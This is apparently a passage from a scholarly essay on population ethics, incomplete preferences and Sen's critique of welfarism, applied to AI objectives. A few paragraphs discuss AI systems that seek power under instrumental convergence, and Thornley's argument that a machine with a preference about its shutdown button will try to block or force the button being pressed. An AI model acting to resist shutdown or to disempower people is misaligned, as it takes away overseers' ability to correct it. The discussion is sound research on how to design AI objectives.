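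Averaging avoids this result, because the averages are 100 and 1. But suppose the 1,000 people at welfare 100 already exist, and the choice is between adding 1,000 moderately happy people at 50 and adding ten people in torment at −100. Adding the happy people lowers the average to 75, while adding the tormented people lowers it only to about 98, so averaging ranks adding the tormented people as the better option.

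A third formula subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding. With a threshold of 10, a life at welfare 1 counts as −9, so no number of such lives can outweigh the excellent ones. But Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, points out that under this formula, adding people with positive welfare below the threshold can be worse than adding someone whose life is worse than nothing. Adding ten people at welfare 5 changes the score by 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while adding one person at −10 changes it by only −20.

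A formula that combines total and average welfare can still rank a large enough population of poor lives above a small population of excellent ones. If the score is the total plus 10,000 times the average, the 1,000 excellent lives score 1,100,000 and the 200,000 poor ones score 210,000, but two million lives at welfare 1 score 2,010,000. Eckersley argues more generally that a weighting that suits today's population can fail once technology allows a much larger one.

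### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that rule out a better formula of this kind. The simplest has four conditions, each of which assumes that the outcomes are alike in every respect except people's welfare:

1. *Quality.* There is at least one population, with everyone at the same very high level, that is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
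2. *Inequality Aversion.* Take any group of well-off people, a lower level of welfare, and a level in between. If the number of people at the lower level is large enough, putting everyone at the level in between is at least as good.
3. *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
4. *Dominance Addition.* Making everyone who exists better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.

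Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests. As Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, it is compatible with a theory that requires a hundred people to rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person falling from 20 to 10. It mainly excludes theories that give absolute priority to the best off.

Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, reduces the proof to a chain of three steps. These four populations illustrate it:

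| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| W | 1,000 people at 100 |
| X | 1,000 people at 101 and 199,000 people at 1 |
| Y | 200,000 people at 2 |
| Z | 200,000 people at 3 |

Suppose W is a population that satisfies Quality, and 199,000 is a large enough number for Inequality Aversion.

- X is at least as good as W, by Dominance Addition. The original 1,000 people are better off and the new lives are worth living.
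- Y is at least as good as X, by Inequality Aversion. A thousand people lose 99 each, but 199,000 people gain 1 each and everyone is now equal.
- Z is better than Y, by Egalitarian Dominance.

It follows that Z is better than W. But Quality requires W to be at least as good as Z, because everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. The same steps work with bigger numbers if Quality needs a larger population than W, or if Inequality Aversion needs more than 199,000 people.

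Like the cycle of the three patients P, Q and R, this is a conflict of judgements, but these judgements are much harder to give up. Unlike Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about voting, it does not depend on ruling out comparisons between one person's welfare and another's.

Declaring some populations incomparable does not by itself avoid the contradiction. In 1999, Arrhenius proved a related theorem that does not assume a complete ordering. The contradiction remains because the conditions themselves require certain comparisons. If Quality requires W to be at least as good as Z, then an objective that leaves the pair open does not satisfy Quality. People who want to leave comparisons open must also weaken some of the conditions, for example by requiring only that W not be worse than Z.

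### How much has to stay open

Eckersley recommends this compromise for any system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates doctors' time, assesses risk in criminal courts or controls weapons. He calls a complete ordering in such a system an ethical "type error", the programmer's term for using the wrong kind of data. He describes two replacements and proves how much uncertainty each needs.

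One option is a partial ordering, which can return "better", "worse", "equal" or "cannot compare". Ideally, the designer would leave a single comparison open and satisfy the other three conditions. Suppose the open pair is Z and W. The other three conditions make X at least as good as W, Y at least as good as X, and Z better than Y. Together they make Z better than W, so the pair is not open. The four comparisons form a loop, so whichever one the designer leaves open, the other three determine it. At least two must therefore stay open.

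The designer need only leave two comparisons open, W against X and W against Z. The remaining verdicts, that Y is at least as good as X and that Z is better than Y, are consistent. The objective then does not rank the 1,000 excellent lives against any of the large populations.

The other replacement assumes that some complete ordering may be right but nobody knows which, and it gives each candidate a probability. Every complete ordering violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a quarter or more. A designer can keep all four at exactly a quarter by choosing four orderings that each violate exactly one condition, a different one each time, and giving them equal probability. For a cycle of n steps, the quarter becomes 1/n.

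No amount of data can lower this limit. If a program reported 95% confidence in each of the four comparisons, its chances of error would add up to only 20%, which is impossible for any set of probabilities over complete orderings.

For the same reason, on Eckersley's account, learning the function from people's paired choices does not avoid the problem. Suppose 90% of people approve each of the four steps, and an engineer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to their answers. To match the answers on one step, the score would have to rise by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. But the four steps lead back to the starting population, so the changes in score must sum to zero, and the best fit gives all four populations the same score. A population of 200,000 people at welfare 3 then scores no higher than one of 200,000 people at welfare 2, although 90% of people said the first was better.

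Eckersley complains that designers usually interpret a person's hesitation as ignorance or indifference, when the person may be torn between things that cannot be traded off against each other. A model that interprets this conflict as indifference ranks the options as equally good.

Eckersley also suspects that uncertain objectives would make powerful machines safer. Almost any definite, open-ended goal gives a machine a reason to stop others from interfering, a pattern AI researchers call instrumental convergence. He conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower others in almost all cases, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of goals. He has proved neither conjecture, and his main evidence is an analogy with totalitarian movements, which have often been morally certain. The analogy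 may mislead, because a machine that cannot decide between total and average welfare might still find that controlling the electricity supply would help with both.

### Which comparisons to leave open

Eckersley's proof shows how many comparisons must stay open but not which ones. Parfit kept Dominance Addition and rejected Inequality Aversion. He considered a long sequence of populations that descends from excellent lives to poor ones in small steps. In one step, the best-off people's welfare falls from 101 to 99 while a second group's rises from 95 to 99. Most people would call this an improvement. Parfit said the two populations are only "imprecisely" equal, much as Einstein and Bach might be equally great without being exactly equal. Imprecise equality does not carry over from one step to the next, so the sequence no longer shows that its last population is better than its first.

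His reason was that each step gives up some of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship, for a gain in quantity or equality, and that these values conflict. He admitted that this is implausible for a step as small as the one from 101 to 99, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to believe.

Arrhenius replies that the step need not involve this conflict. The best things in life may improve for the people who rise from 95 to 99. Or everyone may keep the same best things, while the step only spreads pain more evenly. A life could contain sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of suffering so bad that the life as a whole is barely worth living. In a sequence that ends with lives like this, nobody has lost the best things, so nothing makes the comparisons imprecise.

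If a vast population of these mixed lives is better than the excellent one, then by Egalitarian Dominance an equally large population of drab lives at a slightly higher level is better still. Parfit therefore could not consistently accept the Repugnant Conclusion for mixed lives and reject it only for drab ones.

Arrhenius adds that the sequence can be built from even smaller steps. In each step, one of the best-off people loses slightly, and some number of worse-off people each gain at least as much. Even if one such gain cannot be compared with one such loss, a thousand or a million gains should eventually outweigh the loss. An objective therefore leaves too much open if it never ranks the two outcomes, however many people gain.

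### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang finds the same kind of gap as in population ethics when someone chooses a dessert. In *Hard Choices*, a person tastes a slice of apple pie and a lemon sorbet and judges that neither tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But the person may still judge that neither is better. So the original desserts were not equally tasty, even though neither was tastier.

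No utility function can represent these judgements. If the pie has a utility of 5, the sorbet must also have 5, since anything else would make one of them better. The pie with cream must have more than 5, which makes it better than the sorbet.

Chang chose taste partly to answer the objection that the person simply doesn't know which dessert is better. People have authority over what tastes better to them at the moment. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain the difficulty either, since nobody can state the value of a lifetime achievement in units of apple pie, yet it is clear which adds more to a life.

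Chang's own explanation, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), is that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be *on a par*. To show that such things are comparable, she uses a chain of small differences. Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a very bad composer, so the two are comparable. She then imagines a series of composers, each slightly better than the last, that ends with Mozart. If a small improvement cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.

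This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson argues in *Heaps and Chains* (2014) that Chang's chain relies on the same faulty reasoning, because "comparable" is vague. Chang anticipated the objection and denies that the hard cases are borderline cases. The dispute matters less for a decision algorithm than it may seem, because no pair of numbers can represent how two options relate if they are either on a par or incomparable.

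Chang applies parity to population ethics in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2021). She argues that at some point in Parfit's sequence, a population is no longer better than the one before it, but only on a par with it. She believes Arrhenius overlooked this possibility by assuming comparable things must be better, worse or equal. But Eckersley's limit depends only on the transitivity of "at least as good as", and neither of two things on a par is at least as good as the other, so the comparison between them still counts as open. Parity may explain what an open comparison is, but at least two comparisons must still stay open.

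Leaving some comparisons open also weakens the inference from choices to preferences. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) considers what a program learns when Alice picks the pie over the sorbet. On the standard model, she must like the pie at least as much as the sorbet, so the program predicts that she will also choose the pie with cream over the sorbet. If the desserts are on a par, the prediction has no basis, because her first choice did not reveal a ranking.

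### Several utilities instead of one

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon connect this to supervision in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). They prove that in an assistance game with a person who sometimes makes mistakes, the machine will keep deferring to that person only if it represents its own uncertainty about the person's utilities.

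A supervisor who has to choose between two ambulance plans but cannot compare them might pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A machine that assumes the supervisor has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to the supervisor.

Benavoli and colleagues would let the supervisor answer that both plans are acceptable, and they fit several utility functions to the answers instead of one. In one of their examples, an option scores 9.47 on one utility and 3.05 on another. It beats an option that scores 7.25 and 1.79 because it is higher on both. Neither it nor an option that scores 9.10 and 8.88 beats the other, because each is higher on one utility, so both remain acceptable. In a simulation with 60 options, 100 choices of this kind were enough for a program to recover the shape of both hidden utilities.

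The rule for making the list matters too. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two utilities. All three stay on the list if an option is removed only when another beats it on every utility. But a rule that keeps only the options that are best on at least one utility removes (4, 4), which may be the compromise most people would want.

A rule that keeps every unbeaten option can leave easy comparisons open. A patient who would gain 30 years and has waited nine minutes does not beat one who would gain one year and has waited ten, because the second patient has waited longer. A programmer can settle such cases by giving each minute of waiting a range of weights, such as 0.05 to 0.2 life-years, and ranking one patient above another only if that patient comes out ahead at every weight in the range. The first patient then ranks higher, because the second patient's extra minute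 of waiting counts for at most 0.2 life-years, while the first would gain 29 more years of life.

| Patient | Gain | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 years | 30 minutes |
| Q | 5 years | 20 minutes |
| R | 6 years | 10 minutes |
| S | 30 years | 0 minutes |

S comes before P, because S would gain 26 more years and P's half-hour counts for at most 6. S also comes before Q and R. But the comparison between P and Q stays open, because at the lowest weight Q's extra year is worth more than ten minutes of waiting, and at the highest it is worth less. The other comparisons among P, Q and R stay open for the same reason, so the cycle disappears. The range of weights is still an ethical premise, because if the highest weight were 0.09 instead of 0.2, R would come before P and Q.

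Benavoli and colleagues want some choices to follow a firmer priority instead of being left open. They reconsider a proof by Thornley that a machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. A machine capable enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Giving obedience a finite value is not enough. If obeying a shutdown order is worth 1,000 points, the machine will disobey whenever finishing its task is worth 1,001.

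One proposed solution is a layered, or lexicographic, utility, which gives each outcome a list of numbers. The machine compares the first numbers and looks at the second only if the first are equal. With obedience in the first layer and the task in the second, (1, 0) beats (0, 1,000,000). No gain on the task outweighs even a small chance of disobedience, so there is no break-even gamble between them. This violates the continuity axiom, so no single utility function can represent these preferences.

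A layered utility departs from von Neumann and Morgenstern differently from a partial ordering, because it leaves no comparison undecided. Its absolute priority is attractive for shutdown orders, but it can also paralyse a machine. If one plan has a 99.9999999% chance of obedience and another has a 99.9999998% chance, the machine must choose the first, even if the second would do a million times more good. The task matters only when the chances are exactly equal, which may almost never happen. In population ethics, putting excellent lives in the first layer would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but violate Inequality Aversion, since no number of gains to the worse off could make up for losing those lives.

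### What a machine does when it cannot compare

An ambulance has to go somewhere, even if the objective leaves the comparison between P, Q and R open. Eckersley says a system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equal, or do research that might settle the comparison. He says none of these is ideal.

Doing nothing leaves all three patients waiting, which is probably worse than any of the open options. Choosing at random between P, Q and R is easier to defend, since many people think a coin toss is fair when claims are equal. Asking a person works only if there is time and the person has something to add. That person may hold the same conflicting judgements. Eckersley also warns that people miss important principles and can approve a series of decisions that ends badly.

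The version with probabilities makes it clearer what a system should do. For instance, a system could take the option most likely to be best if it leads the next by at least 20 percentage points, and otherwise ask. It would act if the split were 70% to 30% and ask if it were 55% to 45%. Eckersley also suggests choosing at random among the options that are sufficiently likely to be best, which would at least avoid sacrificing the same value every time.

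Goodman and Chang think a person's role here is to make a commitment. Chang argues that when the reasons for two options are on a par, people can create a new reason by putting their will behind one of them. Goodman concludes that only people can do this, for example when choosing which definition of fairness a program should apply. This claim is more about moral responsibility than computing, since a program can easily record a choice and act on it consistently.

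But the machine must first detect that it faces such a choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the design of agents that optimise several objectives prevents them from identifying incommensurable options. If so, instructing a machine to ask a person about hard choices is not enough, because it cannot identify when to ask. Chang now leads a publicly funded project, described in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, on how AI systems should handle these choices.

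An older objection is that a trader can exploit gaps in a ranking. Suppose someone has the pie with cream and finds it neither better nor worse than the sorbet. They accept a trader's offer to swap it for the sorbet, then accept a second offer to swap the sorbet for the plain pie. They now have the plain pie, which they consider worse than the pie with cream. The trader can charge them for adding cream and repeat the trades. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many regard it as a reason to have complete and consistent preferences.

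The argument is stronger against cycles than against gaps. Someone who strictly prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P has a reason to pay for every swap, and can keep paying until their money runs out. With a gap in their ranking, they may accept each swap but have no reason to. A machine that trades only for something better will keep the pie with cream. One that tosses a coin whenever its ranking doesn't settle an offer has a one in four chance of ending up with the plain pie.

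A machine can also avoid the loss by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. After trading the pie with cream for the sorbet, it would refuse the plain pie. The drawback is that its choices depend on its history, because a machine that had started with the sorbet could accept the plain pie. Epstein and Segal's formula for fair lotteries also needed a record of the past. The money pump therefore shows that an incomplete objective needs a sensible rule for choosing, not that someone must fill in the gaps.

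### Accepting one unwelcome conclusion

One can also accept Arrhenius's theorem by keeping a complete ordering and giving up one of the conditions. The philosopher Michael Huemer took this approach in 2008, arguing that the Repugnant Conclusion is true and the intuition against it unreliable. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) summarises his reasons. People cannot picture very large numbers and are bad at adding up small amounts, so they may underestimate how much good a vast number of modest lives contains. They may imagine themselves as members of the populations and prefer the one where they would live well. They may also take "barely worth living" to mean a bad life, although such a life is by definition good for the person living it.

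The statement has 29 authors, including Broome, Greaves and Gustafsson, and they disagree about which of these arguments work. They agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough reason to reject a theory, and that the theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the impossibility theorems give no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They do not endorse the Repugnant Conclusion or the formula that adds up welfare.

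This weakens Eckersley's case, because a formula that breaks one of Arrhenius's conditions may still be the right one. But someone who adds up welfare has to accept more than the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains people whose lives are terrible. A thousand people at −100 and 300,000 people at 1 have a total welfare of 200,000, so the formula ranks them above 1,000 people at 100. Huemer's point about large numbers applies here too, but the people at −100 really do have bad lives.

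Some of the 29 authors add that the Repugnant Conclusion may never matter in practice, because no one could create a population large enough. Theories that disagree about it might then agree on every decision that people face. This is more plausible for a health service's decisions than for those of a machine like the one Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, which could build trillions of tiny minds.

Eckersley replies with a political argument that while people disagree so much about which condition to give up, it would be irresponsible to build the choice into a system that makes decisions for all of them. This argument does not depend on the Repugnant Conclusion being false. But the designer of a partial ordering also decides which comparisons stay open and what the system does about them, and people may disagree about those decisions just as much.

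## The view that utility is the wrong thing to specify

An objective that leaves some comparisons open may still depend only on people's utilities. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued for decades that utilities don't provide enough information to judge outcomes, however they are combined. His argument grew out of a theorem about voting. Some AI researchers now make a similar argument against using preferences as a stand-in for values.

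### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow published the theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of a group's members into one ranking for the whole group. In its standard form it assumes a finite group and at least three options, and it has four conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain.* Whatever rankings the members hold, the rule produces a complete and transitive ranking for the group.
2. *Pareto.* If every member prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
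3. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each member ranks X against Y, and not on what anyone thinks of a third option.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no member whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails the first. Suppose three members of a health board are choosing how to spend a grant, and each option would benefit their districts by these amounts:

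| Board member | Ambulances | Clinic | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cal | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Ana and Cal prefer ambulances to the clinic, Ana and Ben prefer the clinic to nurses, and Ben and Cal prefer nurses to ambulances. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. The Borda count never produces a cycle, but it violates independence, which is why four dull answers about campus life could change the order of the essay advice and the grant information.

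Sen argued that Arrow's rules use too little information. They take into account that Ana prefers ambulances to the clinic, but not that her district would gain only slightly more from them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1998), he imagines three people dividing a cake by majority vote, each wanting as much as possible. If they have 50%, 40% and 10% of it, the two with the most can vote to take half of the third person's share. The rankings would be the same if the loser were the richest of the three, so a rule based only on rankings cannot treat the two cases differently.

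If the board may use the numbers in the table, and they are on a common scale, it can add them up. The clinic then scores 18, ambulances 16 and nurses 13. Adding always gives a complete ranking, has no dictator, and compares any two options using only their own numbers. So Arrow's result is more a reason to allow interpersonal comparisons than an obstacle to collective judgement, though someone still has to supply the common scale. Interpersonal comparisons don't resolve every conflict, since Arrhenius's theorem about populations holds even with them.

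### Welfarism

Sen then asked whether even fully comparable utilities are enough. He gave the name *welfarism* to the assumption that they are, which means that if everyone has the same utility in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism* (1979) he tests it with two people and three outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility of person 1 | Utility of person 2 |
|---|---|---|
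| Person 1 is hungry and person 2 has plenty | 4 | 10 |
| Person 2 has had to give some food to person 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Nobody shares any food, but person 1 is a sadist and may torture person 2 | 7 | 8 |

Many people would approve of sharing the food, which raises total utility from 14 to 15 and benefits the person who was worse off. But the torture and the tax result in identical utilities and differ only in other facts, so a welfarist who approves of the sharing must approve of the torture too. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't help, since both outcomes have the same distribution of utility.

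Harsanyi replied to this objection in his 1977 essay by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from the sum. This gives the right answer here, but it also gives up welfarism, because the formula then depends on what each preference is about and where it came from.

Sen objects to a formula's inputs, not to its use of numbers. The theorem behind expected utility allows preferences about anything, including whether anyone gets tortured, so a utility function over outcomes can count rights and needs directly. Sen's example of the sadist therefore shows an omission rather than a combination error, though his best-known example is harder to fix.

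### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen describes two men and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's once-banned novel. One man, Prude, disapproves of the book. The other, Lewd, enjoys it. There are three possible outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
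| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it.

Suppose each man has the final say over one private matter. Prude decides whether he or nobody reads the book, and he prefers nobody, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd decides whether he or nobody reads it, and he prefers to read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto condition ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it.

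These three verdicts form a cycle. Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Whichever outcome society picks, another is better according to one of the principles. Sen proved that this happens to any rule that accepts all possible preferences, respects the Pareto condition and gives at least two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes. His proof, unlike Arrow's, does not assume independence, so the problem remains even if the rule takes into account how strongly people feel.

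Economists seldom questioned the Pareto principle, the mildest one a welfarist can hold, so Sen's result surprised them. Sen concluded that a shared preference should sometimes count for less because of what motivates it. Both men want Prude to read the book only because each wants to interfere in what the other reads. Adding up preferences has the same weakness. If 1,000 residents want to ban ten people's religious practice, the sum gives full weight to their wish to interfere in other people's lives.

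Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to trade their rights away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Both would prefer this outcome to Lewd reading it, and both would have agreed to it. Sen doubted that a liberal should welcome the contract, since enforcing it would mean checking whether Prude was really reading.

Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what others may do to a person and do not belong in a ranking of outcomes. Society ranks only the outcomes that those limits leave open. On this view, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, and neither violates anyone's rights, although both would have preferred that Prude read it. Treating rights as limits on action settles what a decision algorithm should do in this case, but it sometimes means accepting an outcome that everyone likes less than another.

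### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

Sen's second challenge to welfarism is that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may stop wanting what they cannot get. They take pleasure in small mercies and keep their hopes modest, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. If we judge their lives by a formula that measures satisfaction, we will then see little wrong with them.

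Sen found an example in a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about one in forty widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. He later pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where people lived much longer than in Bihar yet reported far more illness. People in Kerala had probably learned to recognize illnesses that people in Bihar took for granted, because they had better schooling and medical care.

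Suppose a charity has one scholarship and gives it to whichever applicant is less satisfied with her education. One applicant left school at 18, had hoped to go to university, and rates her satisfaction at 4 out of 10. The other never learned to read, never expected to, and rates hers at 7. The first applicant gets the scholarship. The ratings measure satisfaction accurately, but the second woman's low expectations, which are part of her disadvantage, count as a reason not to help her.

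Defenders of preferences reply that the formula should count what people would want if they were well informed and free to choose. Someone must then decide which of a person's wishes her circumstances have distorted. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) distinguishes the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour from a person who deliberately shapes her desires to suit her life, though both end up content with less. A person who adjusts to a serious injury may be living well by any standard, and it would be insulting to discount her contentment. Sen's examples show that satisfaction can mislead, but they provide no test for when it does.

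### What people are able to do and be

Sen's alternative, introduced in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, is to judge people's situations by their *capabilities*. In his terms, *functionings* are the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, reading, moving about or taking part in public life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings open to them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting has a greater capability because they could eat.

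He wanted to correct formulas based on incomes as well as those based on utilities. Suppose two people share an income of 100, and one has a disability that halves the utility she gets from any amount. Her utility is half the square root of her income, and the other person's is the full square root. Maximizing total utility means giving the disabled woman 20 and the other person 80, because the other person gets more utility from the same amount of money. An equal split of incomes is kinder but ignores that she may need a wheelchair to go where the other can walk. If the aim is to give both the ability to get about, she should receive more than half.

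The standard objection is that capabilities have no common unit. Suppose one policy scores 8 on health and 4 on political freedom, and another scores 5 and 6. If health gets a weight of w and freedom gets 1 − w, the first policy is better whenever w is above 0.4. Ranking the policies therefore requires choosing weights, which produces another formula that could combine the values wrongly.

Sen accepted that the ranking would often be partial. He suggested that public discussion could narrow the range of reasonable weights, and that this may be enough. If everyone agrees that w lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the first policy ranks higher even if they don't agree on an exact number. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum went further and listed ten central capabilities, with a minimum level of each that a just society owes everyone. Her minimums rule out some trade-offs, but a government that can't afford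 all ten can't use them to decide which shortfall to reduce first.

Governments and journalists wanted a single number anyway. In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme launched the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Sen had doubts about so crude a measure, but he helped design it because the economist Mahbub ul Haq convinced him that only a single number could compete with national income for attention. The economist Martin Ravallion later calculated the trade-offs implied by the 2010 version of the index. An extra year of life expectancy counted for less than a dollar of annual income per person in the poorest country, and for thousands of dollars in the richest countries. Probably none of the designers believed this, but it followed from the way of averaging they had chosen because it looked reasonable.

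### Preferences as a stand-in for values in AI

The argument came into AI through systems that learn from people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, objects that preferences are *thin*. A preference for one option over another expresses only that the first is better, not why. Concepts such as honesty, health and beauty are *thick*, because they both describe and evaluate.

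Preferences don't include the reasons behind them, and this matters most in new situations. Suppose a woman always takes the train instead of flying. She may be afraid of flying, worried about emissions or short of money. If an airline introduces cheap flights on an electric plane, she will stay on the train if she is afraid, but may switch if her concern was emissions or money. Her past choices fit all three explanations, so a program that has learned only her preferences has to guess whether she will switch.

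Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a person's decision in three stages. The person first *evaluates* the options by each relevant concept separately, then *commensurates* the results, weighing them against each other as far as the context allows, and finally *decides*. A dispatcher would judge two patients separately by need, waiting time and whether anyone had promised help, and only then ask how much each consideration matters tonight. The second stage can fail. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country with no political freedom may find no way to weigh the two, and the model then leaves the preference incomplete.

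This describes people, not how machines should be built. It is also hard to learn from behaviour because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, many combinations of values and errors explain the same actions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes narrowing the possibilities by assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Under that assumption, choices made after long thought reveal more about people's values than snap decisions do. The assumption is plausible, and it allows that a smoker who buys a packet every evening may be acting sensibly within those limits, but it adds another premise about what counts as acting sensibly.

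They propose that an AI system follow the norms of the role it fills, as a good doctor or judge does, rather than aim at anybody's preferences. The people it affects should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which is different from giving its user whatever they most want at the moment. A dispatch program would follow the standards of a good dispatcher. Many systems would each follow the standards of their own role, instead of one system maximizing the preferences of humanity.

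The norms of a role already cover much of what utility formulas omit. A dispatcher's code can forbid favouring friends and require keeping promises without assigning a numerical value to either. But a role's existing norms may be bad. In Harsanyi's example of slave-holding societies, there were detailed norms for masters, and everyone with the power to negotiate agreed on them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that all stakeholders must take part in negotiating the norms, which is a moral premise about who counts. Norms can also conflict within a role. If a dispatcher must both keep a promise to one patient and send help to the most urgent case, the role may not provide a way to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues aimed to set out a research agenda, and they do not claim to have a decisive argument for any one of these ideas.

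### Objections to plain text as well as utility functions

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism from individual systems to the institutions around them. When a person wants meaningful connection with friends, a recommendation program records this as engagement, its owner reports daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each layer may serve the one above it perfectly while none of them tracks the connection the person wanted.

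They blame this partly on the way each layer represents value. Preferences inferred from behaviour mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone's behaviour can look the same whether they put a career before relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others. Economists have tried to filter out choices made under bad conditions or without full information, but Edelman and colleagues reply that the theory of preferences provides no way to determine which conditions are bad or what information is enough. Anyone who applies the filter is already relying on a view about what is good for people. Elster's example of the fox raised the same difficulty for Sen.

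Preference models also leave out the reasons behind disagreements. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits because some speech threatens people's dignity. The two sides can debate these reasons and perhaps revise their positions. A preference model records only that they rank two policies in opposite orders, just as it would if one group preferred tea and the other coffee.

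Many AI developers have turned to written principles instead, an approach that Edelman and colleagues call *values-as-text* and consider too loose. Suppose a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without solving the problems. All three could count as helpful. If the developer adds "but be safe" after some accident, nobody can predict how the two principles will interact, and if the model then does harm, it is hard to find out which one it misread. Written principles can also be mere slogans, such as "The AI should be fun", which came from a public exercise in writing principles for an AI.

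Their alternative is a family of *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value without choosing the values. They compare these restrictions to a grammar, which determines what is a sentence but not what anyone talks about. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth. Another is that a norm counts only if a community practises it. Some of these models follow Sen directly. For example, Alex John London and Hoda Heidari define the benefit of AI assistance in terms of capabilities and functionings.

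The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Someone who starts with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might, after reflection, say they want the girl to be able to consult mentors with more life experience. The method records this as a value, meaning something to pay attention to when choosing. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation has become wiser, and an algorithm uses these judgements to find the group's wisest values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even when their own value did not win.

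That is impressive agreement on such a divisive subject, though people can find a procedure fair even if its results are wrong. The interview may also push people towards gentle, general statements that few would oppose. The second step combines many people's comparisons, so it can produce the same kind of cycle as the health board's. If Ana, Ben and Cal disagree about wisdom in the way they disagreed about the grant, a majority will judge each value wiser than one rival, and a different majority will judge it less wise than another. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

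### What alignment papers mean by values

Smart and colleagues checked these critics' description of the field by counting papers. They started from four papers on training AI systems with human feedback, each cited more than 1,000 times. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and concern value alignment, sorted them by number of citations, and kept 94 that treat values as a central subject. Two of the five annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

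| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Do not identify whose values they mean | 91% |
| Treat values as measurable | 90% |
| Use utility maximization | 87% |
| Use preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Neither define nor describe values | 79% |
| Describe values thinly | 66% |
| Treat values as static | 53% |
| Base values on principles | 9% |
| Describe values thickly | 3% |

Only 29 of the 94 papers reported how many people had rated the model's answers, and the number was usually below 100.

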